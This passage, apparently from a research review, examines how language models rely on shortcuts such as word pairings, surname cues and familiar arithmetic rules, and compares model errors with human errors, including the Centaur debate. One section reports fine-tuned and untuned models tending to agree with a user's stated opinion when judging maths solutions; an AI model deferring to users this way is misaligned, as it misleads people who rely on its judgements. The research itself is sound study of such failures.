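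In models trained on direct statements, performance on the simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Those changes had no effect on multiple-choice performance, which depended on the lowest third of the layers. In models trained on indirect statements, performance on both tasks depended on the lowest third.

This is good evidence that direct statements produced two separate changes, one of which helped only with simple questions, but weaker evidence that pairings belong in the middle layers. When the researchers trained only the lowest third of LLaMA 3 8B's layers on direct statements, the model still scored 100% on simple questions and only 51.2% on multiple choice. It had evidently learned the pairings in the lower layers because the others could not change. Resetting a layer also shows only that the task depends on the change in that layer, and the fact itself may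 depend on several layers working together.

### Does the explanation hold for other models?

All of these results come from using 20 pairs of facts to fine-tune models that had already been trained on English. Zhang, Li and Wu did not train any model from scratch. Two 2026 studies of the two-step failure in other settings give reasons to think that pairings are not its only cause.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The biographies stated the facts in five wordings and in varying order, which makes single facts easier to recall. The models answered at least 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 1% of questions that combined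 two facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

They also added text that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. One version gave the birthday of a person's friend without naming the friend. After further training on questions about some of these people, the smallest model correctly answered 54% of two-step questions about the rest of that group. A mixture of formats raised this to 76%. For people who had never appeared in such text, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine versions, and a second model design gave the same result.

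These models could recall the single facts but not combine them, so a low two-step score doesn't prove that a model has learned only a pairing. It is less clear why LLaMA 3 reached 92.5% without any text that combined the two invented facts. It was trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, which may have taught it to combine facts in general, and each question came after worked examples. Karmim and colleagues did not test anything like the colour passages, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

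*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes the failure to the design of standard models, whose upper layers don't reliably apply the second step to new combinations. Models that pass the text through the same layers repeatedly did better, though not perfectly. In earlier work with the same kind of data, training models to write out the intermediate step raised accuracy on new combinations to nearly 100%. A model that has to name Copperton before naming the animal can answer a two-step question as two one-step questions.

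### Planting a link between surnames and attributes

The experiments described so far vary how a text states a fact. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead varied the strength of a misleading cue. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained models on biographies of half of them. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

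A number called ρ sets the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person gets the value that goes with their surname, and otherwise a random one. If there are k possible values, the share of people whose attribute matches their surname is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With 100 possible birth cities, this is 1% when ρ is 0 and 90.1% when ρ is 0.9. The biographies are accurate in both cases, so errors can't come from false statements in the training text.

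Wang and colleagues tested five methods for detecting the models' made-up answers. They asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training text and 2,000 people who did not exist. They created the second group by changing the middle names of the first, so both groups had the same surnames. Most of the methods used the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its own answer, and one was a classifier that used the model's internal numbers.

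Some methods worked well when ρ was 0. As ρ increased, all the methods got much worse, and the models more often gave the answer linked to the surname. The same happened when the researchers added the invented biographies to the training of an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. Linking an attribute to the wording of the question, rather than to a surname, also made detection harder.

The models' confidence may be well calibrated here. If ρ is 0.9 and new people follow the same pattern, a guess based on the surname will be right about 90% of the time. The models' mistake is answering questions about people who don't exist. A confidence score measures how likely an answer seems, whatever the reason, so it can't show whether the model has memorized facts about the person or is relying on the surname.

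Wang and colleagues support this with a proof about simpler learning methods. In their set-up, a strong cue predicts one of two labels correctly 99% of the time, so the ideal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They prove that if a method fits its training data perfectly and still generalises well, its confidence on new cases with the cue will approach 0.98. Those answers would pass any confidence cut-off below 0.98. Detection would be easy if a method only memorised its training data, but that method would be useless on new cases.

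### Training the models to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to decline questions that it can't answer. Wang and colleagues added questions about unknown people, with "I don't know" as the right answer, to make up 12% of the fine-tuning data. As ρ increased, the models declined fewer of the questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer of those about known people. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as models with 100 million.

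Almost all of the lost accuracy came from "I don't know" responses to questions about people in the training text, rather than from wrong answers. The models probably still stored many facts about these people but had become worse at distinguishing them from people who weren't in the text.

The researchers also looked for the effect in existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, with questions from SimpleQA. They measured the link between a name in the question and one in the model's answer as

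$$J = \frac{\text{Wikipedia articles that mention both}}{\text{Wikipedia articles that mention at least one}}$$

When this overlap was higher, models rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. For two smaller open models, most detection methods did little better than chance on the questions with the highest overlap. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" is 0.0785 for the wrong society and 0.0099 for the right one.

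This part of the study shows only a correlation, like the earlier work on co-occurrence counts. The surname experiment is much better evidence about cause because the researchers changed the strength of the link themselves.

### Filtering out frequent pairs

Remedies can also provide evidence about what caused an error. If weakening a cue removes the error, the cue probably contributed to it, provided the remedy changed nothing else important.

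Kang and Choi compared GPT-J's errors with document counts and found that the model preferred words that often appear with the subject. To try to reduce this preference, they removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of fine-tuning facts in which the answer was most strongly paired with the subject. For comparison, they instead removed the same number of facts at random.

On the full set of facts before filtering, the version of GPT-J trained without frequent pairs did better on rare facts and worse on frequent ones. This is partly a result of how the comparison was designed. With a 50% filter, that version is trained on all of the rarer facts and the other on only about half of them, so the first should remember more of them even if its preferences are unchanged.

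The two models performed about the same on facts that were in neither version's fine-tuning data, which are a fairer test. Filtering the fine-tuning data therefore had not changed how GPT-J recalls rare facts in general. But this doesn't show that pairings are harmless, because GPT-J still has whatever it learned from its original training text, which was not filtered.

### Changing the text or resetting parameters

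Of the remedies tested, indirect text worked best on the invented facts. Zhang, Li and Wu also tested it on MQuAKE-T, a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia.

Their other remedy keeps the direct statements. They fine-tuned a model, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original values, and fine-tuned it again on the same text. The idea is that once the model can predict the text from a narrow habit, it has no error left to learn from. Removing the habit brings the error back, and the lower layers can keep learning. These are the scores on questions that combine facts:

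| Model and facts | Direct text | Direct text with reset | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, invented facts | 38.8% | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, MQuAKE-T | 61.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Wikipedia articles | 30.9% | 33.0% | – |
| LLaMA 3 70B, invented facts | 35.0% | 46.2% | 91.2% |
| LLaMA 3 70B, MQuAKE-T | 77.9% | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B, Wikipedia articles | 37.3% | 38.6% | – |

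Because the reset leaves the training text unchanged, the gain supports the view that a shortcut can stop a model from learning more, although the second round of training could explain some of it. The gain is only one or two points on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so shortcuts may block less learning when the text is more varied than ten fixed sentence patterns.

The advantage of indirect text is also much smaller on the real facts, at 13 points for the 8B model compared with 54 on the invented ones. That model already answered 81.3% of the simple MQuAKE-T questions before fine-tuning. Much of the training therefore repeated facts it could already supply, so this test isolates the effect of the training text less well.

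Both remedies require access to the model's parameters. Someone also has to identify the facts before writing indirect text, and would probably need another language model to rewrite ordinary prose this way.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which is called outcome supervision. Process supervision also rewards correct intermediate steps. In principle, this should discourage shortcuts that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

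In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 472 maths problems. They also used a version of each problem with a changed rule, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The shortcut here is a familiar rule of arithmetic rather than a pair of words.

| Model | Supervision | Usual rules | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
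| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process supervision raised scores by less than two points under the usual rules but by between 15 and 30 points under the changed rule, so an ordinary maths test would not have shown nearly all of the benefit. Some models trained on outcomes wrote down the new rule correctly but then calculated with the usual one.

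Chen and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer pushes models towards shortcuts. Their table supports the narrower claim that models depend less on the familiar rule after process supervision than after outcome supervision. It gives no scores from before training, so the models may have relied on the rule just as much at the start. Process supervision also needs a reliable way to check each step, which is harder outside mathematics. The largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters.

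Another approach is to hide the cue while the model works. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, had a model solve each part of a problem in a separate context, without seeing the rest of its working. It stayed accurate on problems much longer than those in training, while a model that could see all its working failed on problems only slightly longer. The second model could take shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in the training problems.

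### Averaging over edited versions of the question

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the model as it is and edit the question. They make one copy of the question for each possible value of the cue, get the model's prediction for each copy, and average the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s \, M(x_s)$$

Here x_s is the question with the cue set to s, M is the probability the model gives to one of the two answers, and the weights w_s add up to 1. The simplest version weights all the copies equally.

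In one test, a model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the user adds an opinion about it. Suppose the model gives "correct" a probability of 90% when the user thinks the solution is correct, 60% when the user is unsure and 30% when the user thinks it is wrong. The average of these three probabilities is 60% whichever opinion the user expressed, so the opinion no longer affects the result.

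In the other test, models had to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with the person's gender as the cue. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on data in which one value of the cue went with one answer 95% of the time. They then tested the models on data with the link reversed, so nearly every test question was a conflict item. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct solution, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

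| Models and task | Original question | Equal-weight average | After fine-tuning on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the cue, maths solutions | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned with the cue, occupations | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| Not fine-tuned, maths solutions | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Not fine-tuned, occupations | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

An AUROC of 0.062 means the fine-tuned models ranked a wrong solution above a correct one 94% of the time. The averaging changes only the cue, not the model, so the improvement to 0.700 is strong evidence that the cue caused most of these errors. It also shows that the models could still partly tell correct solutions from wrong ones, although their original answers suggested otherwise. The models without fine-tuning did almost as badly on the maths solutions, so they must have already tended to agree with the user.

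The method requires a tester to know the cue and its possible values, and to be able to change the cue without changing the right answer. The second condition is often hard to meet for word pairings, which Matton and colleagues did not test. In "What colour is the sky?", the cue is "sky", and replacing it with "grass" changes the answer. The car-wash question is more suitable because a tester can change the 50 metres to 5 kilometres and the person still needs to drive. But the tester has to know in advance that the distance doesn't matter, and the question is meant to test whether the model knows this.

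## Comparing the model's errors with people's

A model that follows a misleading association may be making a mistake people also make. Given "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove", many people answer that the soup gets warmer, although it isn't on the stove. To find out whether a model reaches its answers the way people do, researchers have to compare its errors with people's.

### What would count as a human-like mechanism

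Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a model and a person make the same errors. Suppose each gets 71% of a set of two-option questions right. They give the same answer to every question if they fail exactly the same ones, but to only about 59% (0.71² + 0.29²) if their errors are unrelated.

Making the same errors on the same questions is better evidence, but some questions are harder for almost any system, for example because they involve more steps. Ordinary test items can also make very different systems look alike. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to come across, and compared their answers with those of nine models, ranging from counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2. On randomly chosen sentences, all nine predicted people's choices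 about equally well. On pairs chosen because two models disagreed, GPT-2 did much better than the two-word counts. When the researchers rewrote sentences to make the models disagree more, the weakest models predicted people's choices far less than half the time.

The evidence is stronger if people and the model also respond to an intervention in the same way. Researchers can change one detail of a question, set a time limit or teach a rule, and check whether both sets of answers change alike. A system that shares people's errors only by coincidence would probably not share these changes. But a model trained on enough human behaviour might reproduce the changes through a different process from the one people use.

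The best evidence would be that the model's errors and people's errors have similar internal causes. Researchers would have to find what causes an error in each, and show that disturbing those causes has the same effect in both.

### Everyday questions for people and models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short questions they had written about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers. Some questions ask for an outcome, such as whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Others ask for a cause, such as whether Ali bumped the lamp or the glass when the glass breaks.

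People got 71% right on average, while GPT-5.2 got 87% and DeepSeek-R1 got 90%. The open model gemma-4-12b matched people most closely but got only 61% right. The most accurate models were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often make.

For the open models, Studdiford and Lupyan also measured the model's raw score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. A margin above zero means that the model prefers the right option. These are the averages for eight of the 11 categories:

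| Type of question | People's accuracy | Margin in gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action leaves the object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves the object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| In front or behind, with a distant landmark | 75% | 4.5 |
| In front or behind, with a nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
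| Compass directions, with a distant landmark | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, with a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |

The categories are in almost the same order in both columns. Across all 11 categories and both question formats, the correlation was 0.89, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.95 because it is based on 22 averages. The correlation may also be somewhat high because gemma-4-12b was the best match among many models.

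The correlation can be high even if people and the model often give different answers. On compass questions about nearby objects, people were usually right, but the model favoured the wrong option on average. The match was also weaker within a category. Among questions about what made an object move, those that were one standard deviation easier for gemma-4-12b were 11 percentage points easier for people. The difference was 5 points for the 42 open models together.

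Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, also found that models that are better assistants can be worse at predicting how people respond. They measured how well models predicted each person's responses in psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models nearly always did better than the versions trained to follow instructions or reason. The difference was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, however, the six open models closest to people were all instruction-tuned. The two studies used different tasks and measured similarity differently, so they don't show which kind of model is more human-like in general.

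### Changing one word and repeating the questions

Studdiford and Lupyan also tested whether an irrelevant word affects people and models in the same way. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. With "stew" in place of "coffee", fewer than 1% correctly answered that the stew gets colder. On a set of such questions, gemma-4-12b's margins had a correlation of 0.40 with people's accuracy. Changing the word is an intervention, so this result is better evidence than the match on the original questions, but the correlation accounts for only 16% of the variation.

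As with the car-wash question, some of the wrong answers may come from sensible readings of the story, since a reader might assume Ali is about to heat the stew.

To check whether people were just guessing, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of either 70 or 49 people (they report both numbers). They repeated the questions each person got wrong and asked for an explanation of the second answer. People's scores on the two presentations correlated at 0.60. A wrong first answer made a wrong second answer about 3.8 times as likely (probably an odds ratio). That comparison also requires repeating questions that people got right the first time, but Studdiford and Lupyan don't mention any in describing their method. Still, people sometimes defended their wrong answers, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of them.

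The shared errors could also come from simple word statistics. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for the average frequency of three-word sequences in each question and for how improbable GPT-2 found its wording, and the link between the models and people barely changed. However, both controls measure how common the wording is, not whether "stove" is more strongly paired with "warmer" than with "colder", so a word-pairing shortcut could still produce some of the shared errors. A better control would measure the association between the key words and each answer, for example with PMI from an open corpus.

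### Disturbing parts of the model

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models responsible for the match. These parts are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, although the researchers often call them neurons.

For each question, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, such as "South of" instead of "North of". They wrote three more that changed a detail but kept the right answer, such as a mountain instead of a painting. They then ran the model on the original question, replaced one head's activity with its activity on a changed version, and measured how much the model's margin changed. They counted the head as content-sensitive if changed details had more effect than changed relations, and as structure-sensitive if they had less.

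Next, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off groups of heads by setting their output to zero. In gemma-4-12b, switching off the most content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the correlation with people's answers. Switching off the most structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off randomly chosen heads. The combined results for 15 models showed the same pattern. They conclude that the models encode both kinds of information, but that their answers are human-like because of the content-sensitive parts.

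This is better evidence about cause than a correlation, but the content-sensitive heads may just be more important to the model overall. Switching them off also lowered accuracy more than switching off either of the other groups, and a badly damaged model will probably resemble people less for many possible reasons. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, and later layers depend on their output. Random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison.

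Sensitivity to content can also reflect more than word co-occurrence. A head that distinguishes a painting from a mountain could encode the fact that paintings usually hang indoors, where people seldom use compass directions. Studdiford and Lupyan's "pattern matching" includes such background knowledge, so their results don't show that the models rely on co-occurrence.

### From shared errors to a shared mechanism

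The paper's title refers to mechanisms shared by people and models, but Studdiford and Lupyan disturbed only the models. They acknowledge that they could not examine people's mental representations directly. Their conclusion about people therefore depends on how closely people's answers match the models' answers.

That match could also come from training, which rewards models for predicting text that people wrote, including its mistakes. A model could therefore learn to reproduce the results of human reasoning without copying the process. The experiments with attention heads can't rule this out, because they show only how the model produces its answers.

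DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for questions that people got wrong more often, even after Studdiford and Lupyan accounted for the category, the question format and another model's margins. This result is also consistent with the model and people sharing a process, but any system that works through problems might need longer for harder ones.

A more direct test would intervene on people too, for example by giving them less time to answer, and separately limiting a model's reasoning. If the same details then misled both more often, that would be better evidence for a shared process, though it would not show whether the internal causes are alike.

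### Mistakes that people make too

Some researchers take failures on changed questions as a sign that models lack human understanding. Lake and Murphy (2020) make the related argument in *Word meaning in minds and machines* that language models are tied too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to the goals and beliefs that people express in words. In their view, a system with a human-like grasp of words should be able to describe what it sees, choose words to suit its goals, respond to requests, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change its beliefs based on what it learns from language.

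Lake and Murphy's examples are from 2020 or earlier, and newer models can do some of these things, such as naming the colour of a blue strawberry in a picture. That doesn't prove that the models do them the way people do. Lake and Murphy's criteria are still useful because they cover abilities that a set of written questions can miss.

A model's failure on a changed question is good evidence of a difference from people only if people answer that question correctly. People did much better than models on the changed riddles, so those riddles show a difference. The stew question doesn't, because almost everyone gets it wrong.

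People's reasoning depends on content even in problems of pure logic. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards that show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choices are D and 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break the rule. Most people choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

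People find the same logic easier in a familiar setting. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer and 16 cards.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of such problems to people and to several older models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. One task was to judge whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. For example, suppose all students read and some readers write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because those readers might not be students. People often accept this argument anyway because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students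 are professors. Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models were more accurate when judging by whether the conclusion was believable would have given the right answer. Arguments that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, even within the same condition.

People and models differed more on the Wason task. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would be right one time in six. People and most of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, but the larger models generally did better than people and made different mistakes.

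### Related but impossible words

Metusalem and colleagues (2012) studied how people read words that are related to a scene but make no sense in it. They recorded people's electrical brain activity as they read short stories. In one story, a blizzard closes the schools and children spend the day building a snowman. Some readers saw "jacket" or "towel" instead of "snowman". Neither word makes sense there, but "jacket" is related to snowy weather.

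The researchers measured the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger when the word is harder to fit into the context. The N400 was smaller for related words like "jacket" than for unrelated words like "towel". An association can therefore make a word easier for people to process even when the word makes the sentence absurd.

So a model isn't unlike people merely because it is sensitive to related but impossible words. But the base models that Michaelov and colleagues tested usually preferred the impossible "medication" to the possible "guest". The comparison between "jacket" and "towel" can't show whether people also prefer a related but impossible word to a possible one, because both words are impossible. The N400 also doesn't measure judgements, so a reader may find "jacket" easier to process than "towel" and still reject both sentences.

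Whether the models' preference differs from people's therefore depends on how people's preference is measured. A base model's word probabilities are more comparable to readers' moment-to-moment expectations, while a chat model's answer is more comparable to a considered judgement. To compare people fairly with the base models, researchers would need to record people's responses to the same "guest" and "medication" sentences.

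### Competence and performance

A person who knows how to add can still get a sum wrong when tired. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to comparisons between people and machines, where a difference in scores may come from test conditions. Hu and Frank (2024) found that demands unrelated to the ability being tested lower the scores of smaller language models more than those of larger ones.

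A third reading of failures on changed questions is that both people and models may have an ability that the test fails to bring out. Researchers should allow for this in both cases, because it would be unfair to blame people's errors on distraction and treat the same errors by a model as proof that it can't reason.

Studdiford and Lupyan reply that people's errors in their study were too consistent and predictable to be lapses of attention. That is a good argument against random lapses, but people would also make consistent errors if they misinterpreted the question in the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan could test this by adding a sentence such as "Nobody moves the stew" to the story. If people and models then both answered correctly, the original errors would mostly reflect how they interpreted the story.

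Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract relations. For example, someone who gives the wrong compass direction can think again and notice the mistake. But they argue that people don't usually rely on such representations for quick everyday judgements, such as answering these questions.

The distinction needs limits, or people could use it to excuse any failure. It is more convincing if the system succeeds under some fair condition. For instance, worked examples helped models match invented animals to their properties, but researchers had to check that the models weren't just learning from the examples to rely on position.

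### The dispute over Centaur

The same questions arise in the debate over Centaur, a model of human cognition that a team led by the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz introduced in 2025. The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each prompt is a written record of one person's session, and the model predicts that person's choices.

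*Science* magazine's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than models designed for particular tasks. Centaur also made human-like choices in modified experiments, such as one with three slot machines instead of two.

Critics suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in each person's earlier choices. For example, someone who has just pressed J several times may press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could do better than the specialised models even with no task in the prompt. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

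Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur matched people best. They changed the prompts in three ways:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still did better than the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With a false instruction always to answer J, it again did better on all four.
- With everything removed except the earlier choices, it did better on two.

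Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But Centaur did significantly better with the original prompts in every comparison, so it was using some of what they removed. Without the instructions, the prompts still recorded what happened in each round, such as the kind of tree a participant saw and the points they earned, and a reader could work out much of the task from that.

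The instruction to answer J is a weak test of understanding. Centaur learned to predict what people do, and the rest of the prompt showed a person who wasn't following the instruction. A model that understood both the instruction and the rest of the prompt could reasonably predict that the person would keep ignoring the instruction.

### What happened in a larger test

Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut more widely in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and used eight of them to compare different versions of the prompts from 27 experiments. They did not run these tests on Centaur itself.

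Their measure is based on log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better. With k options, giving each the same probability produces a loss of ln k. The share of the model's advantage over this baseline that remains after a change to the prompt is

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{loss with the changed prompt}}{\ln k - \text{loss with the original prompt}}$$

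R is 1 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than the baseline.

| Version of the prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to a minimum, with details of what people saw and were told replaced by words such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and minimal instructions | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found. But removing the details of each round eliminated the models' advantage, so they weren't relying on earlier choices alone. Oh and Gobet confirmed that earlier choices alone were enough to recover accuracy on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had studied, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

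A model can have a negative R even if it usually favours the option that most people choose. Suppose people choose one of two options 60% of the time and a model gives it a probability of 90%. The model's loss is 0.98, worse than the 0.69 from giving both options 50%. The models had trained on full prompts, so the shortened ones may have made them overconfident. Researchers would need to train models on the earlier choices alone to find out how much those choices can predict.

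In two experiments, Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. In one, people repeatedly chose the odd one out of three objects. The order of the rounds didn't matter in this task, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. This suggests, though from only two experiments, that the models use order when it is informative.

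### What Centaur's authors have said

Live Science asked Centaur's authors about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but received no response before publication. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was involved in neither study, told Live Science that the wider research programme "is not refuted", but he thought the critics had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

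Binz had earlier argued that Centaur captures something human. The New York Times (2025) describes a study in which people watching games similar to rock, paper, scissors could predict the moves of human players but struggled to predict moves generated by an equation. Binz said that Centaur showed the same difference. This is evidence that Centaur has learned human patterns, but those patterns could include the sequences of choices that its critics call a shortcut.

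Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper reports that fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This is evidence against simple memorisation of the training experiments. It doesn't rule out the suspected shortcut, because relying on people's earlier choices could improve predictions on new tasks too. The paper's discussion doesn't address the critics' tests.

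### Predicting people without working like them

Even if Centaur uses the details of each task, it may not use them as people do. In *Science*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers compared it to a digital clock, which shows the same time as an analogue one but works differently inside. He and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. These tests show that Centaur behaves clearly differently from people, so they are stronger evidence against the broad claim than the clock comparison alone.

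The people and the model also took somewhat different tests. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that the original experiments could include pictures and timed responses, while Centaur received written descriptions. Giving people the same descriptions would make the comparison fairer.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether Centaur's results required anything specific to Centaur. They described one of its tasks, an experiment on learning from rewards, to other language models that hadn't been trained on it. Some matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and the differences weren't always statistically significant. The paper also reports that models without this training could closely match patterns of human brain activity. If different models can produce these similarities, the similarities alone can't show that Centaur works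 like a human mind.

Oh and Gobet propose a more limited use for models like Centaur, which is to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If the model predicts people's choices better than an established psychological theory does, researchers can look at where the theory falls short without assuming that the model explains how people choose.
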